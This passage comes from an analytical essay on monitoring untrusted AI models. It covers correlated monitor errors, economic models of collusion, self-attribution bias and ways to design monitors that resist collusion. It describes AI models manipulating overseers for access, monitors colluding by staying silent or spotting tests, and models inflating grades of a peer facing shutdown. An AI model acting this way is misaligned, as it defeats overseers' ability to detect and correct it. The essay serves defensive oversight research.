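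½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all choices of A, so no monitor can score above ½ + ½TV. If an honest model and a hostile one would send the finance manager exactly the same messages, TV is 0 and even the best possible monitor can only guess. If TV is 0.3, the best possible monitor scores 65%.

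Real monitors can fall well below this limit. Xu had nine models look for cases in which an assistant gave one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%, and their scores had no detectable relation to their capability. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability, and a data leak is much more clear-cut than manipulation. Still, a company might gain more from telling its monitor what to compare than from buying a more capable one.

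Zhou, Sheng and colleagues built a system that splits the monitor's judgment into small factual questions. A model answers them from the record of what the agent did, without reading the agent's explanations, and a logic program combines the answers. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel from the day their flight lands. If the flight lands on 16 March and the booking starts on 15 March, the program reports a violation, however well the agent defends its plan. With this method, a judge model with 7 billion parameters was right more than 90% of the time about agents with 72 billion parameters.

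A weak monitor could check a request for access to the billing records in the same way. The method still fails if someone chooses the wrong questions or the monitor misreads the record. It also can't determine whether a particle accelerator design is sound unless someone first breaks the physics into facts that a weak monitor can check.

A stronger model could also point out the problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weak models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. When the judges also read the author's defence of its answer, they became more likely to endorse it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a critic lowered the share of wrong answers they endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

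The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. A weak monitor can thus benefit from a stronger model's ability, provided it checks what the stronger model reports. But the critic in each pairing was the same model as the author, and the experiment gave it no reason to hide the author's mistakes, whereas an untrusted model might have one.

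### When a stronger monitor is worth the risk

Suppose a company must choose between a weak monitor that it trusts and a strong one that it doesn't. Let w be the weak monitor's miss rate and s the strong one's miss rate when it is loyal. Let q be the probability that the strong monitor is disloyal, given that the watched model is disloyal. Assume that a disloyal monitor never flags anything, and that both monitors raise the same number of false alarms.

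The strong monitor then misses every manipulative message with probability q, and a share s of them otherwise. Its overall miss rate is q + (1 − q)s, so it beats the weak monitor when

q + (1 − q)s < w, which means q < (w − s) / (1 − s).

If the weak monitor misses 20% of manipulative messages and a loyal strong one misses 10%, they catch 80 and 90 out of every 100. The weak monitor does better if the strong one loses more than 10 of its 90 catches to disloyalty, so the limit is 10/90, or about 11%.

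| Weak monitor misses | Strong monitor misses when loyal | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 90% | 30% | 86% |

The limit can never be higher than w, even if the strong monitor is perfect when loyal. A company with a good weak monitor therefore has little reason to risk using a strong one. This is probably the case when the message is a request for permissions. The last row might describe the particle accelerator, where a weak monitor misses nearly everything and a strong one is worth considering even if its loyalty is very doubtful.

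The warden simulations give almost the same limit as the first row. A loyal strong warden held the adversary to 10.8%, a weak one held it to 13.5%, and a warden that stayed silent would presumably have left it at 34.7%. The strong warden is therefore better when

10.8 + q × (34.7 − 10.8) < 13.5,

or when q is below about 11%. A disloyal monitor could also do worse than stay silent, for example by assuring the target that the adversary was honest. If that raised the adversary's success to 50%, the limit would fall to about 7%.

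It would be a mistake to compare these limits with the chance that the strong monitor is disloyal in general. The monitor's misses matter only when the watched model is manipulating someone, and that is also when a similar monitor is most likely to be disloyal. Suppose any strong model has a 5% chance of being disloyal. If the monitor's loyalty has nothing to do with the watched model's, q is 5% and the strong monitor wins at the 11% limit. Now suppose there is a probability c that whatever made the watched model disloyal also affected the monitor, and that otherwise the monitor has the usual 5% chance. Then

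q = c + (1 − c) × 0.05,

and the strong monitor wins only if c is below about 6%. Even a slight connection between the two models is enough to cancel its advantage.

A copy of the watched model is closely connected to it. If training gave the model a goal that conflicts with the company's, the copy has that goal too, and q may be close to 1. The exception is disloyalty that comes from the model's instructions, since a copy with different instructions might be perfectly loyal. The simulations fit this exception, because the strong warden was the adversary's own model, instructed to protect the target. The 10.8% is therefore a result for a copy when q is 0, which a company can't assume about a model whose training it doesn't trust.

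If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, even the large allowance in the table's last row may be too small. If q is 95%, a strong monitor that catches 70% of manipulative messages when loyal catches only 3.5% on average, which is less than the weak monitor's 10%.

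## How much do extra monitors help if they make the same mistakes?

A company could add a second monitor to catch messages the first one misses, and let a message through only if neither flags it. How much this helps depends on how often the two monitors miss the same messages. Researchers call errors correlated when two models make them on the same items more often than they would by chance.

Suppose each monitor has a miss rate of m. For every manipulative message, score a monitor 1 if it misses the message and 0 if it catches it, and let r be the correlation between the two monitors' scores. The covariance of the scores is the probability that both monitors miss, minus m². The variance of each score is m(1 − m). Since r is the covariance divided by the variance,

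P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each monitor misses 20% of manipulative messages, then out of every 100, 4 get past both monitors when r = 0, 8 when r = 0.25, 16 when r = 0.77, and 20 when r = 1, at which point the second monitor adds nothing. Researchers have measured correlations close to 0.25 and 0.77 between language models on other tasks.

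Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models with different error rates, p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

By this formula, if the added monitor misses 40% of manipulative messages but its errors are fully independent, 8 in 100 would get through. The same number would get through if it missed 20% with r = 0.25, so a monitor that misses more messages can be an equally useful second one if its mistakes are different enough.

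### The cost in false alarms

Flagging a message on either monitor's word also adds their false alarms together. If each monitor flags a share a of the honest messages, and their false alarms have correlation r, the pair flags

2a − [a² + r × a(1 − a)].

When a = 5% and r = 0, this comes to 9.75%. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 100 of them manipulative, and assumes that misses and false alarms are equally correlated. The last column shows what happens if we instead keep one monitor and lower its threshold until it catches as many messages as the pair. We calculated that column with the same bell-curve model as before.

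| Correlation | Manipulative messages caught | False alarms, two monitors | False alarms, one monitor with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 965 | 2,286 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 848 | 1,384 |
| 0.77 | 84 | 603 | 655 |
| 1 | 80 | 495 | 495 |

Adding a second monitor is much better than lowering the threshold if the monitors' errors are independent, but the two options are nearly equivalent when the errors have a correlation of 0.77. Changing the threshold also doesn't require running another monitor.

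The company could instead flag a message only when both monitors object, but their agreement is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. With independent errors, the pair would catch 64 of the 100 manipulative messages and raise only 25 false alarms, so 72% of its flags would be right. With r = 0.77, only 16% would be right, hardly better than the 14% for a single monitor.

### How alike models' mistakes are

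How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree often anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses CAPA, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability that each model assigns to each answer. For two monitors with equal miss rates that give yes-or-no verdicts on manipulative messages, CAPA equals r.

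The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Upgrading both monitors may therefore lower the miss rate m but raise r. If an upgrade halved m to 10% but raised r from 0.25 to 0.77, about 8 messages in 100 would still get past both monitors, the same as before.

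Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 others had answered questions correctly. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A monitor could likewise be lenient with a similar model without deliberately failing to report it.

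Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied which models share errors, using 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Stanford's Helm. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Sharing a developer raised this rate by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. But accurate models tended to share wrong answers even when their developers and architectures differed. Two Helm models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

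The 60% figure can't go into the formula for two monitors, because two monitors that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree. Gorbett and colleagues studied something closer to a pair of monitors. They asked 15 open-weight models from five families to accept or reject true and false claims, then compared the models' written answers with readings of their internal states, taken by simple classifiers called probes.

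The probes' errors were no less correlated than those of the written answers. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the written answers, a difference small enough to be chance. With another type, the probes' errors were clearly more correlated. Two probes still accepted the same false claim less often than two written answers did (9.1% of false claims against 13.3%), but only because each probe was more accurate. On average, the second probe disagreed with the better probe on about two fifths of the better probe's errors. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% of false claims depending on the pair and dataset, so a company would learn more from testing its own two monitors than from any average.

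The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability that each of 568 events would happen, then subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast to get its error. The average correlation between errors across pairs of models was 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

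This figure probably overstates the problem for monitors. All the forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes, which may have been impossible to foresee. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The models are also fairly old. For yes-or-no verdicts, a correlation of around 0.25 to 0.4 seems a better guide, and 0.77 is a useful bad case to plan for.

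### More than two monitors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a larger panel gains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the researcher compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

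n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Majority voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A company could keep correct objections from being outvoted by flagging a message whenever any monitor objects. In Kohli's results, all nine judges were wrong on only 51 of 1,000 items, whereas a typical judge was wrong on more than 300. But all nine were right on just 290,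 so at least one judge was wrong on most items, which suggests that a similar panel would raise many false alarms.

With three or more monitors, knowing the correlation between each pair isn't enough to calculate how many messages get past all of them. For example, three monitors might each miss 20 of 100 manipulative messages, with no correlation between any two monitors' errors. If the errors were fully independent, 0.8 messages would get past all three on average. But the number could also be 0 or 4 with the same miss rates and pairwise correlations.

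Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and finds that the difference matters in practice. All 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be as low as 3% or as high as 8%. A company with several monitors should therefore count directly how many test messages get past all of them.

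### Why manipulation could be different

None of these studies measured errors in detecting manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues tested wardens from seven model families, but one at a time. A warden's notes also change the rest of the conversation, so comparing success rates wouldn't show whether two wardens miss the same messages. Researchers could find out by running several wardens on the same finished conversations.

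The correlation between monitors' errors might be lower for manipulation, which has no answer key, than on tests with clear answers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models' votes had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 when they checked a review against a list of known errors, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide without a list whether a criticism was valid. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of AI agents, model judges agreed much less about manipulation than about whether an agent was pursuing its goal efficiently. These are correlations between verdicts, not errors. Judges may also disagree because each is guessing, in which case r would be low but m would be high.

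There are also reasons to expect a higher correlation. Monitors may rely on the same superficial features. *MentalManip* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues as manipulative, and that GPT models tended to mistake profanity for manipulation. If two monitors both make this mistake, they will raise many of the same false alarms. Two monitors that look for the same eight cues will both miss a tactic that isn't among them. And an untrusted model chooses what it writes, so its messages could fall into the monitors' shared blind spots more often than random test questions would.

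Unreliable labels make it hard to measure how strongly monitors' errors are correlated. *PieArena* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, had two trained annotators count the lies in each conversation, and their counts had a correlation of only 0.64. Suppose researchers label 100 messages as manipulative, but 10 are actually harmless and both monitors correctly let them pass. If each monitor independently misses 20% of the other 90, it will appear to miss 28 messages on average, and the two will appear to share 13.6 misses. Their misses will then appear to have a correlation of 0.29, all of it caused by the wrong labels.

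### Different developers

The easiest remedy is to buy the second monitor from another company, which seems to help a little. Using one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two monitors each miss 20% of the messages they should catch, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the number that get past both from 9.8 to 8.2 in 100. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both miss rates to 15% would reduce it to 6.8. In the study itself, the rate of shared errors was about one percentage point lower across families than within them with one type of probe, and slightly higher with the other. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

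Monitors from different companies can make the same mistakes, partly because the companies train on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. Some tasks also make a particular mistake likely. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed together more often than independent errors would explain. In the repeat, AI agents wrote 48 versions using different models and programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if their errors had been independent. A common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

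Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which the other two in its group could outvote. But the worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

### Different information

Giving the monitors different evidence looks more promising, because some misses come from what a message leaves out. Suppose 10 of every 100 manipulative messages are impossible to recognise from the text alone, so every monitor that reads only the text misses them. If each monitor also misses 10 of the other 90, and those misses are independent, about 11 messages get past two monitors. Adding more text-only monitors cannot bring that figure below 10. A monitor that compares the finance manager's request with the billing log could catch some of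 those 10, even if it is a weaker model.

The monitor that reads the log could also ignore the watched model's arguments, so that a persuasive message can't mislead both monitors. It would miss pressure and flattery, but the other monitor checks for those. Reading a model's internal states seems a less convincing way to get different information because of the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found. But they paired probes with probes and written answers with written answers. Pairing a probe with a written answer might work better, and so might giving the two monitors separate records, but the size of either benefit is unknown.

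### Different questions

Rewording the monitors' instructions does almost nothing to reduce the correlation between their mistakes. When Kohli tried it, the average correlation went from 0.391 to 0.394. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways. To lower the correlation, a company would need to give its monitors different jobs, such as asking one whether a message applies pressure and another whether a narrower permission would be enough. A monitor can fail at one of these jobs without failing at the other, though the studies here don't measure how much dividing the jobs lowers the correlation.

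Asking models opposite questions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model answered both questions consistently but wrongly, and a contradiction check cannot expose a mistake that both models make consistently.

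A company could ask each monitor whether the corrections require access to all billing records, and also whether access to forty would be enough. A monitor that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. This check works for permissions, but it is hard to write an exact opposite of "this message is manipulative", since a message can be partly manipulative.

### People checking a random sample

Comparing monitors with each other can't reveal messages that they all wrongly pass. People can find these by reading a random sample of the unflagged messages, preferably without seeing the monitors' verdicts, which they might defer to. Kohli estimates that panels of people contain about twice as many independent votes as panels of models. People and models may still make some of the same mistakes, since models learn from human writing.

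Reviewers find more errors for the same effort if the messages are ranked before review, at least on familiar material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that two probes had both accepted. Errors made up 31% to 48% of its top tenth, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. On a dataset that the detector hadn't seen, its advantage could nearly vanish. In one case, errors made up 40% of its top tenth and 36% of a random selection. A company that reads only the highest-ranked messages could therefore overlook a new kind of manipulation, so it makes sense for reviewers to spend some of their time on randomly chosen messages.

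Monitors could be missing most manipulative messages even if people find none in a random sample of unflagged messages. If people read 300 and find no manipulation, they can be about 95% confident that the rate of manipulation among unflagged messages is below 1%. But 1% of 9,000 unflagged messages is 90, nearly all of the manipulative messages in the earlier example.

To measure how many errors the monitors share, the company could run both on test messages that it knows to be manipulative. It would need a lot of them. If 8 out of 100 get past both monitors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%. For monitors that each miss 20%, that range covers anything from independent errors to a correlation of 0.7. If 80 out of 1,000 get past both, the correlation range narrows to roughly 0.15 to 0.37.

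## Could a monitor side with the model it watches?

Testing a monitor with manipulative messages can show how many it misses, but not why. Suppose the accounting model tells the finance manager that a new permission will lapse at the end of the quarter, when it won't, and the monitor passes the message. The monitor may not have noticed the deception, and a second monitor may make the same honest mistake. It may have noticed something odd but been unintentionally lenient because the message resembles its own writing. Or it may have recognised the deception and kept quiet so that the model would get its access. Deliberately staying silent to benefit the watched model is collusion.

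The manager sees an unflagged message in every case, but the remedies differ. Giving the monitor access to the permission settings could correct an honest mistake, and presenting the message differently can make the monitor somewhat less lenient. A colluding monitor has already detected the problem, so better information won't make it flag the message.

To collude, a monitor must prefer the outcome in which the watched model gets its way. It must also be able to recognise its partner, because staying silent about a message from the company's own testers gains it nothing and could expose it. Finally, it must expect its partner to do its part. If the watched model would use its new access for something the monitor doesn't care about, or if another monitor will probably report the message anyway, the monitor takes a risk by staying silent and gains nothing. A company can try to remove any of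 these conditions. This is hardest when the monitor is a copy of the watched model, because a copy has the same goals and can predict its partner's behaviour from its own.

### The price of silence

Economists have studied a similar problem among people since 1986, when Jean Tirole published a model of a firm with an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows how easy the job is, but the owner doesn't, so a worker with an easy job can pretend it's hard and collect extra pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can hide the proof but can't forge it. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, credit Tirole with the first study of bribes in such a hierarchy.

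Let D be what the worker loses if the supervisor reports. The worker will then pay up to D for silence. Secret payments are awkward to make, so suppose that only a share k of the money's value reaches the supervisor. (Tirole's 1986 model had no such loss, and a version from 1992 added it.) The supervisor stays honest if the owner's reward for reporting, s, is at least as large as the bribe:

s ≥ kD.

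If D = 100 and k = 0.6, the worker can offer the supervisor 100, of which the supervisor receives 60, so the owner must pay at least 60 for a report. The report saves the owner 100, which leaves a gain of 40. If k were 1, the owner would have to pay the full 100 and would gain nothing, while at k = 0.1 the owner would need to pay only 10. An owner may therefore save more by making side payments harder than by bargaining over the reward.

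The owner can recover part of the reward through a lower basic wage. If the supervisor finds proof one time in ten, a reward of 60 adds 6 to average pay, and a supervisor who didn't mind risk would accept a basic wage 6 lower. Most people dislike risk and would accept only a smaller cut, so preventing collusion usually costs the owner something.

In a buffer, D is what access to the billing records is worth to a hostile model, and k is the share of that value the monitor gets by keeping quiet. If the monitor has unrelated goals and no way to trade favours, k may be close to 0. If it is a copy with the same goal, k is 1 even if the watched model gives it nothing in return, because the copy values the access just as much. To get the copy to report the watched model, the company would have to offer it something worth as much as the goal itself, and it is hard to see what that would be.

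Harsher penalties for the watched party can make collusion harder to prevent. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Kofman and Lawarrée found that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. In the example above, if the worker also pays a fine of 50 when the supervisor reports, silence is worth 150 to the worker. A bribe of that size would leave the supervisor with 90, so the reward for reporting has to rise from 60 to 90. A company that promises to delete any model caught manipulating might likewise give its monitors a stronger reason to keep quiet, if they care what happens to the model.

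Models sometimes behave as if they side with other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), models that graded another model facing shutdown raised its scores. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said the team didn't know why. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm left over from safety training, and a real preference for keeping other models running. Only the last would be a motive for collusion in the ordinary sense. Under any of these explanations, a sensible precaution is to ask the monitor what a message contains without telling it what will happen to the model it watches.

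### A second auditor

The 1993 model also has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. Kofman and Lawarrée showed that the best contract may send in external auditors at random. For a buffer, the internal auditor could be a strong monitor that the company doesn't trust, and the external auditor could be a person with access to the records.

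A simplified calculation shows how often the external auditor has to come. Suppose it checks a share γ of the cases in which the internal auditor reports nothing, and always finds the hidden proof. The worker then loses the 100 after all, and the internal auditor pays a penalty P. Silence is worth only (1 − γ)D to the worker, so even without a reward the internal auditor stays honest if

γP ≥ k(1 − γ)D, which means γ ≥ kD / (P + kD).

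With kD = 60 and a penalty of 60, the external auditor must check half the cases. With a penalty of 540, one case in ten is enough. But a person who reads a manipulative message won't always recognise the manipulation, so the company would need more checks or a larger penalty than these figures. The penalty also has to be something the monitor would act to avoid.

A company may have no auditor that it can fully trust. For this case, Kofman and Lawarrée propose sending two corruptible supervisors at once and setting them against each other. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and gets a reward R, while the liar pays a penalty P. The worker has at most D to spend on both bribes, which is 50 each in the running example if we assume that the full payment arrives. Let R and P both be 60. The supervisors, Ann and Ben, then face these payoffs:

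| | Ben reports | Ben stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports | Ann 0, Ben 0 | Ann 60, Ben −10 |
| Ann stays silent | Ann −10, Ben 60 | Ann 50, Ben 50 |

Ann does better by reporting whatever Ben does, because 0 beats −10 and 60 beats 50, and the same is true for Ben. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off silent but neither can rely on the other to stay silent. The owner doesn't have to pay the rewards, since both supervisors report. Kofman and Lawarrée note that the arrangement requires the supervisors not to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the situation recurs.

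Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so the owner might prefer to send the second only some of the time. In the model, large penalties alone can't prevent collusion under this arrangement, because if both supervisors take the bribe, nobody exposes anyone and nobody pays the penalty. Suppose the second supervisor comes half the time, neither knows who came first, and the reward is 90. A supervisor who expects the other to collude will accept any bribe above 30, and the worker can afford to offer nearly 67.

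The owner can solve this by sometimes telling the second supervisor that a colleague has already been there and reported nothing. If the informed supervisor then sees that the job is easy, they know the colleague lied. Exposing the lie earns 90, so they won't accept a smaller bribe. If the owner reveals the order half the time and sets the penalty at 220, an uninformed supervisor will want at least 62 to run the risk, but the worker can now offer no more than 60, so the deal falls through.

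A chain of supervisors is less promising. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers guardians who each watch the next and have no ethical motives. If any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. A company that adds a second monitor to watch the first therefore can't assume that each layer reduces the problem.

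### Testing the monitor

In these models, supervising takes no effort, so the only question is whether the supervisor reports what it sees. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to make someone look at all when nobody else can check. In a 2010 draft, Rahman gives the example of a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would lead Bob to report one without looking, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch would fail in the same way. With a flat wage, Bob could skip the work.

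Rahman answers that the owner should sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights Bob gets paid only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. In a similar case that the draft works through, the owner takes money one night in ten, and Bob gets 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about 1.11 for correctly reporting none. Giving the same report every night, whichever it is, earns him an average of 1 a night, while checking properly earns him an average of 2. If Bob considers the effort of checking equivalent to losing 1, he does equally well either way, and slightly larger payments make checking the better choice.

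A company could test its monitor by mixing known manipulative messages with real ones. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport inspectors in a similar way, by projecting images of bombs onto their screens or trying to smuggle weapons past them. These tests also reveal honest mistakes and leniency, so they are useful even if the monitor has no goals.

One detail of the scheme would not work for an AI monitor. Bob loses his pay if he reports a mismatch on a night when the owner took nothing, even if someone else did. This is harmless in Rahman's model because the scheme deters the other staff from stealing. But an untrusted AI model may keep manipulating anyway, and the same rule would then penalize the monitor for correctly reporting it. The company should score the monitor only on messages whose status the company knows.

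Rahman concedes that the contracts are not collusion-proof. In the formal version, the owner secretly tells a worker to work or to shirk, then pays the monitor for working out which. If the worker tells the monitor what the instruction was, the monitor can collect the money without looking. With AI systems, the company can hide its tests from the watched model, but a monitor that could tell tests from real messages might do well on every test and still fail to report real misbehavior. A good test score is therefore strong evidence of a monitor's ability but weaker evidence of its loyalty.

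### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A monitor earns no wage, and R and P have no obvious counterpart once it is in use. Developers reward and correct a model during training, which changes how it tends to behave but doesn't guarantee that it will care about rewards afterwards. The company can replace a monitor that fails its tests, but this threat deters only a monitor that wants to stay in use. One that cares more about the watched model's goal may be willing to be replaced for it.

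The supervisors in the economists' models can also prove what they found. A monitor that flags an appeal to guilt can't prove that the message is manipulative, and even people who know the definitions well often disagree about this. If the company punished monitors for contradicting each other, it would punish honest judgement, and each monitor would do best by predicting the other's verdict instead of reading the message. The mechanism works better for checking permissions, because a monitor can point to the request and the billing log. Kofman and Lawarrée also rule out false accusations by assuming that a supervisor can't falsify evidence without the worker's help. But a monitor can call an honest message manipulative without any evidence, and could do this to discredit an honest model.

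In these economic models, the worker can promise a bribe and is certain to pay it. Two AI systems that have never communicated can't negotiate a deal, and even if they could, neither would have an obvious way to enforce it. Bribery is therefore a poor model for two unrelated systems, and the economic results may exaggerate the danger from them. The same results may understate the danger from copies of one model, which don't need a deal to cooperate.

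Companies also have powers over a monitor that no employer has over a supervisor. They can erase its memory after every message, read everything it receives and writes, and test it thousands of times at little cost. Erasing its memory prevents it from building up a history of returned favours, which is how people often sustain collusion, but leaves its goals unchanged.

### Going easy on its own work

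A monitor can protect a model without having any goal. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate how correct or risky an action was, and varied where the action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In another version, the action appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. They also had models produce and rate an action in a single reply.

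All ten models were more lenient in at least some settings when the conversation presented the action as their own. The researchers measured the effect on accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen piece of working code higher than a randomly chosen piece that doesn't work. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. One monitor scored 0.99 on its own code when it read the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

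In a hundred such pairs, the monitor would put one in the wrong order in a new conversation, and 8 to 11 otherwise. The practical loss can be larger than this sounds. If the ratings follow the bell-curve model used earlier for screening, the sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC).

If the company sets the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the working code, the monitor catches about 95% of the faulty code at an AUROC of 0.99. It catches 63% at 0.92 and 54% at 0.89.

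Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the monitor raised its ratings of faulty code more than its ratings of working code. In one of the other settings, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure code change. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Models occasionally rated their own actions much more harshly instead, but this was five to ten times less common.

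The bias was weak or absent when models rated another model's code. With the same prompts, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the wording of the request can't explain the drop. But in a set of computer-use scenarios, which included phishing emails and fake security warnings, some ratings shifted noticeably even though the monitor hadn't produced the actions.

Telling a model who wrote something made little difference to its rating. In the test of insecure code, prompts that said "you wrote this", named another author or gave no author typically produced average ratings within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation. Removing the author's name from a message is therefore a weak safeguard.

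A new conversation probably helps because the monitor then has no earlier reply to be consistent with. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment that affects later judgement, though they haven't established the mechanism. Giving one model more room to reason before it answered didn't consistently help, so the new conversation seems to matter more than extra reasoning.

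Most buffers would avoid the worst of this, since a separate monitor normally starts with its own conversation. The risk is greater if a company asks the accounting model itself, at the end of a chat, whether its last message was manipulative. This setup is simpler to build, and it is cheaper because the system can reuse work it has already done. It is also easy to test badly, because a company that tests it on a fixed set of messages from other models may see something like the 0.99 and never discover how the model treats its own messages.

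A new conversation might not remove a different bias, self-preference, in which a model favours its own writing over other text. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier studies that link this bias to models recognising their own text, or to the text being familiar, meaning the model can easily predict each next word. One of those studies found that the preference extends to related models. Starting a new conversation does not make the text less familiar. Still, the monitor that scored 0.99 in a new conversation was reading its own code, so familiarity did little visible harm in that test. It could matter more when a monitor checks for manipulation, which leaves more room for judgement than whether a program passes its tests.

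The experiments used fairly simple tasks and short conversations, and none measured how monitors rate persuasive messages to an overseer. But they show that what looks like collusion can arise in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. If a monitor rates one model leniently, the company should first put the same messages into new conversations and see whether the leniency disappears. If it remains, the cause could be familiarity, a shared blind spot or a shared goal, and the company can't tell which from the ratings alone.

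### Many different monitors

If one monitor might collude, a company could use many that have little in common. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in the later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that this can work even with systems far more capable than people. Drexler argues that designers control the conditions that determine whether highly capable AI systems band together against the people who use them, contrary to the common assumption that they inevitably will.

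Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly, observe what the others do, and carry out their plan even if some of them refuse to join. It is hardest among many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, when they can exchange little information, make each decision without memory of the last, and know little about the wider situation. Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to build systems of the second kind, because competing proposals give better answers, varied critics find more faults, and fixed models that treat each problem separately give more stable results.

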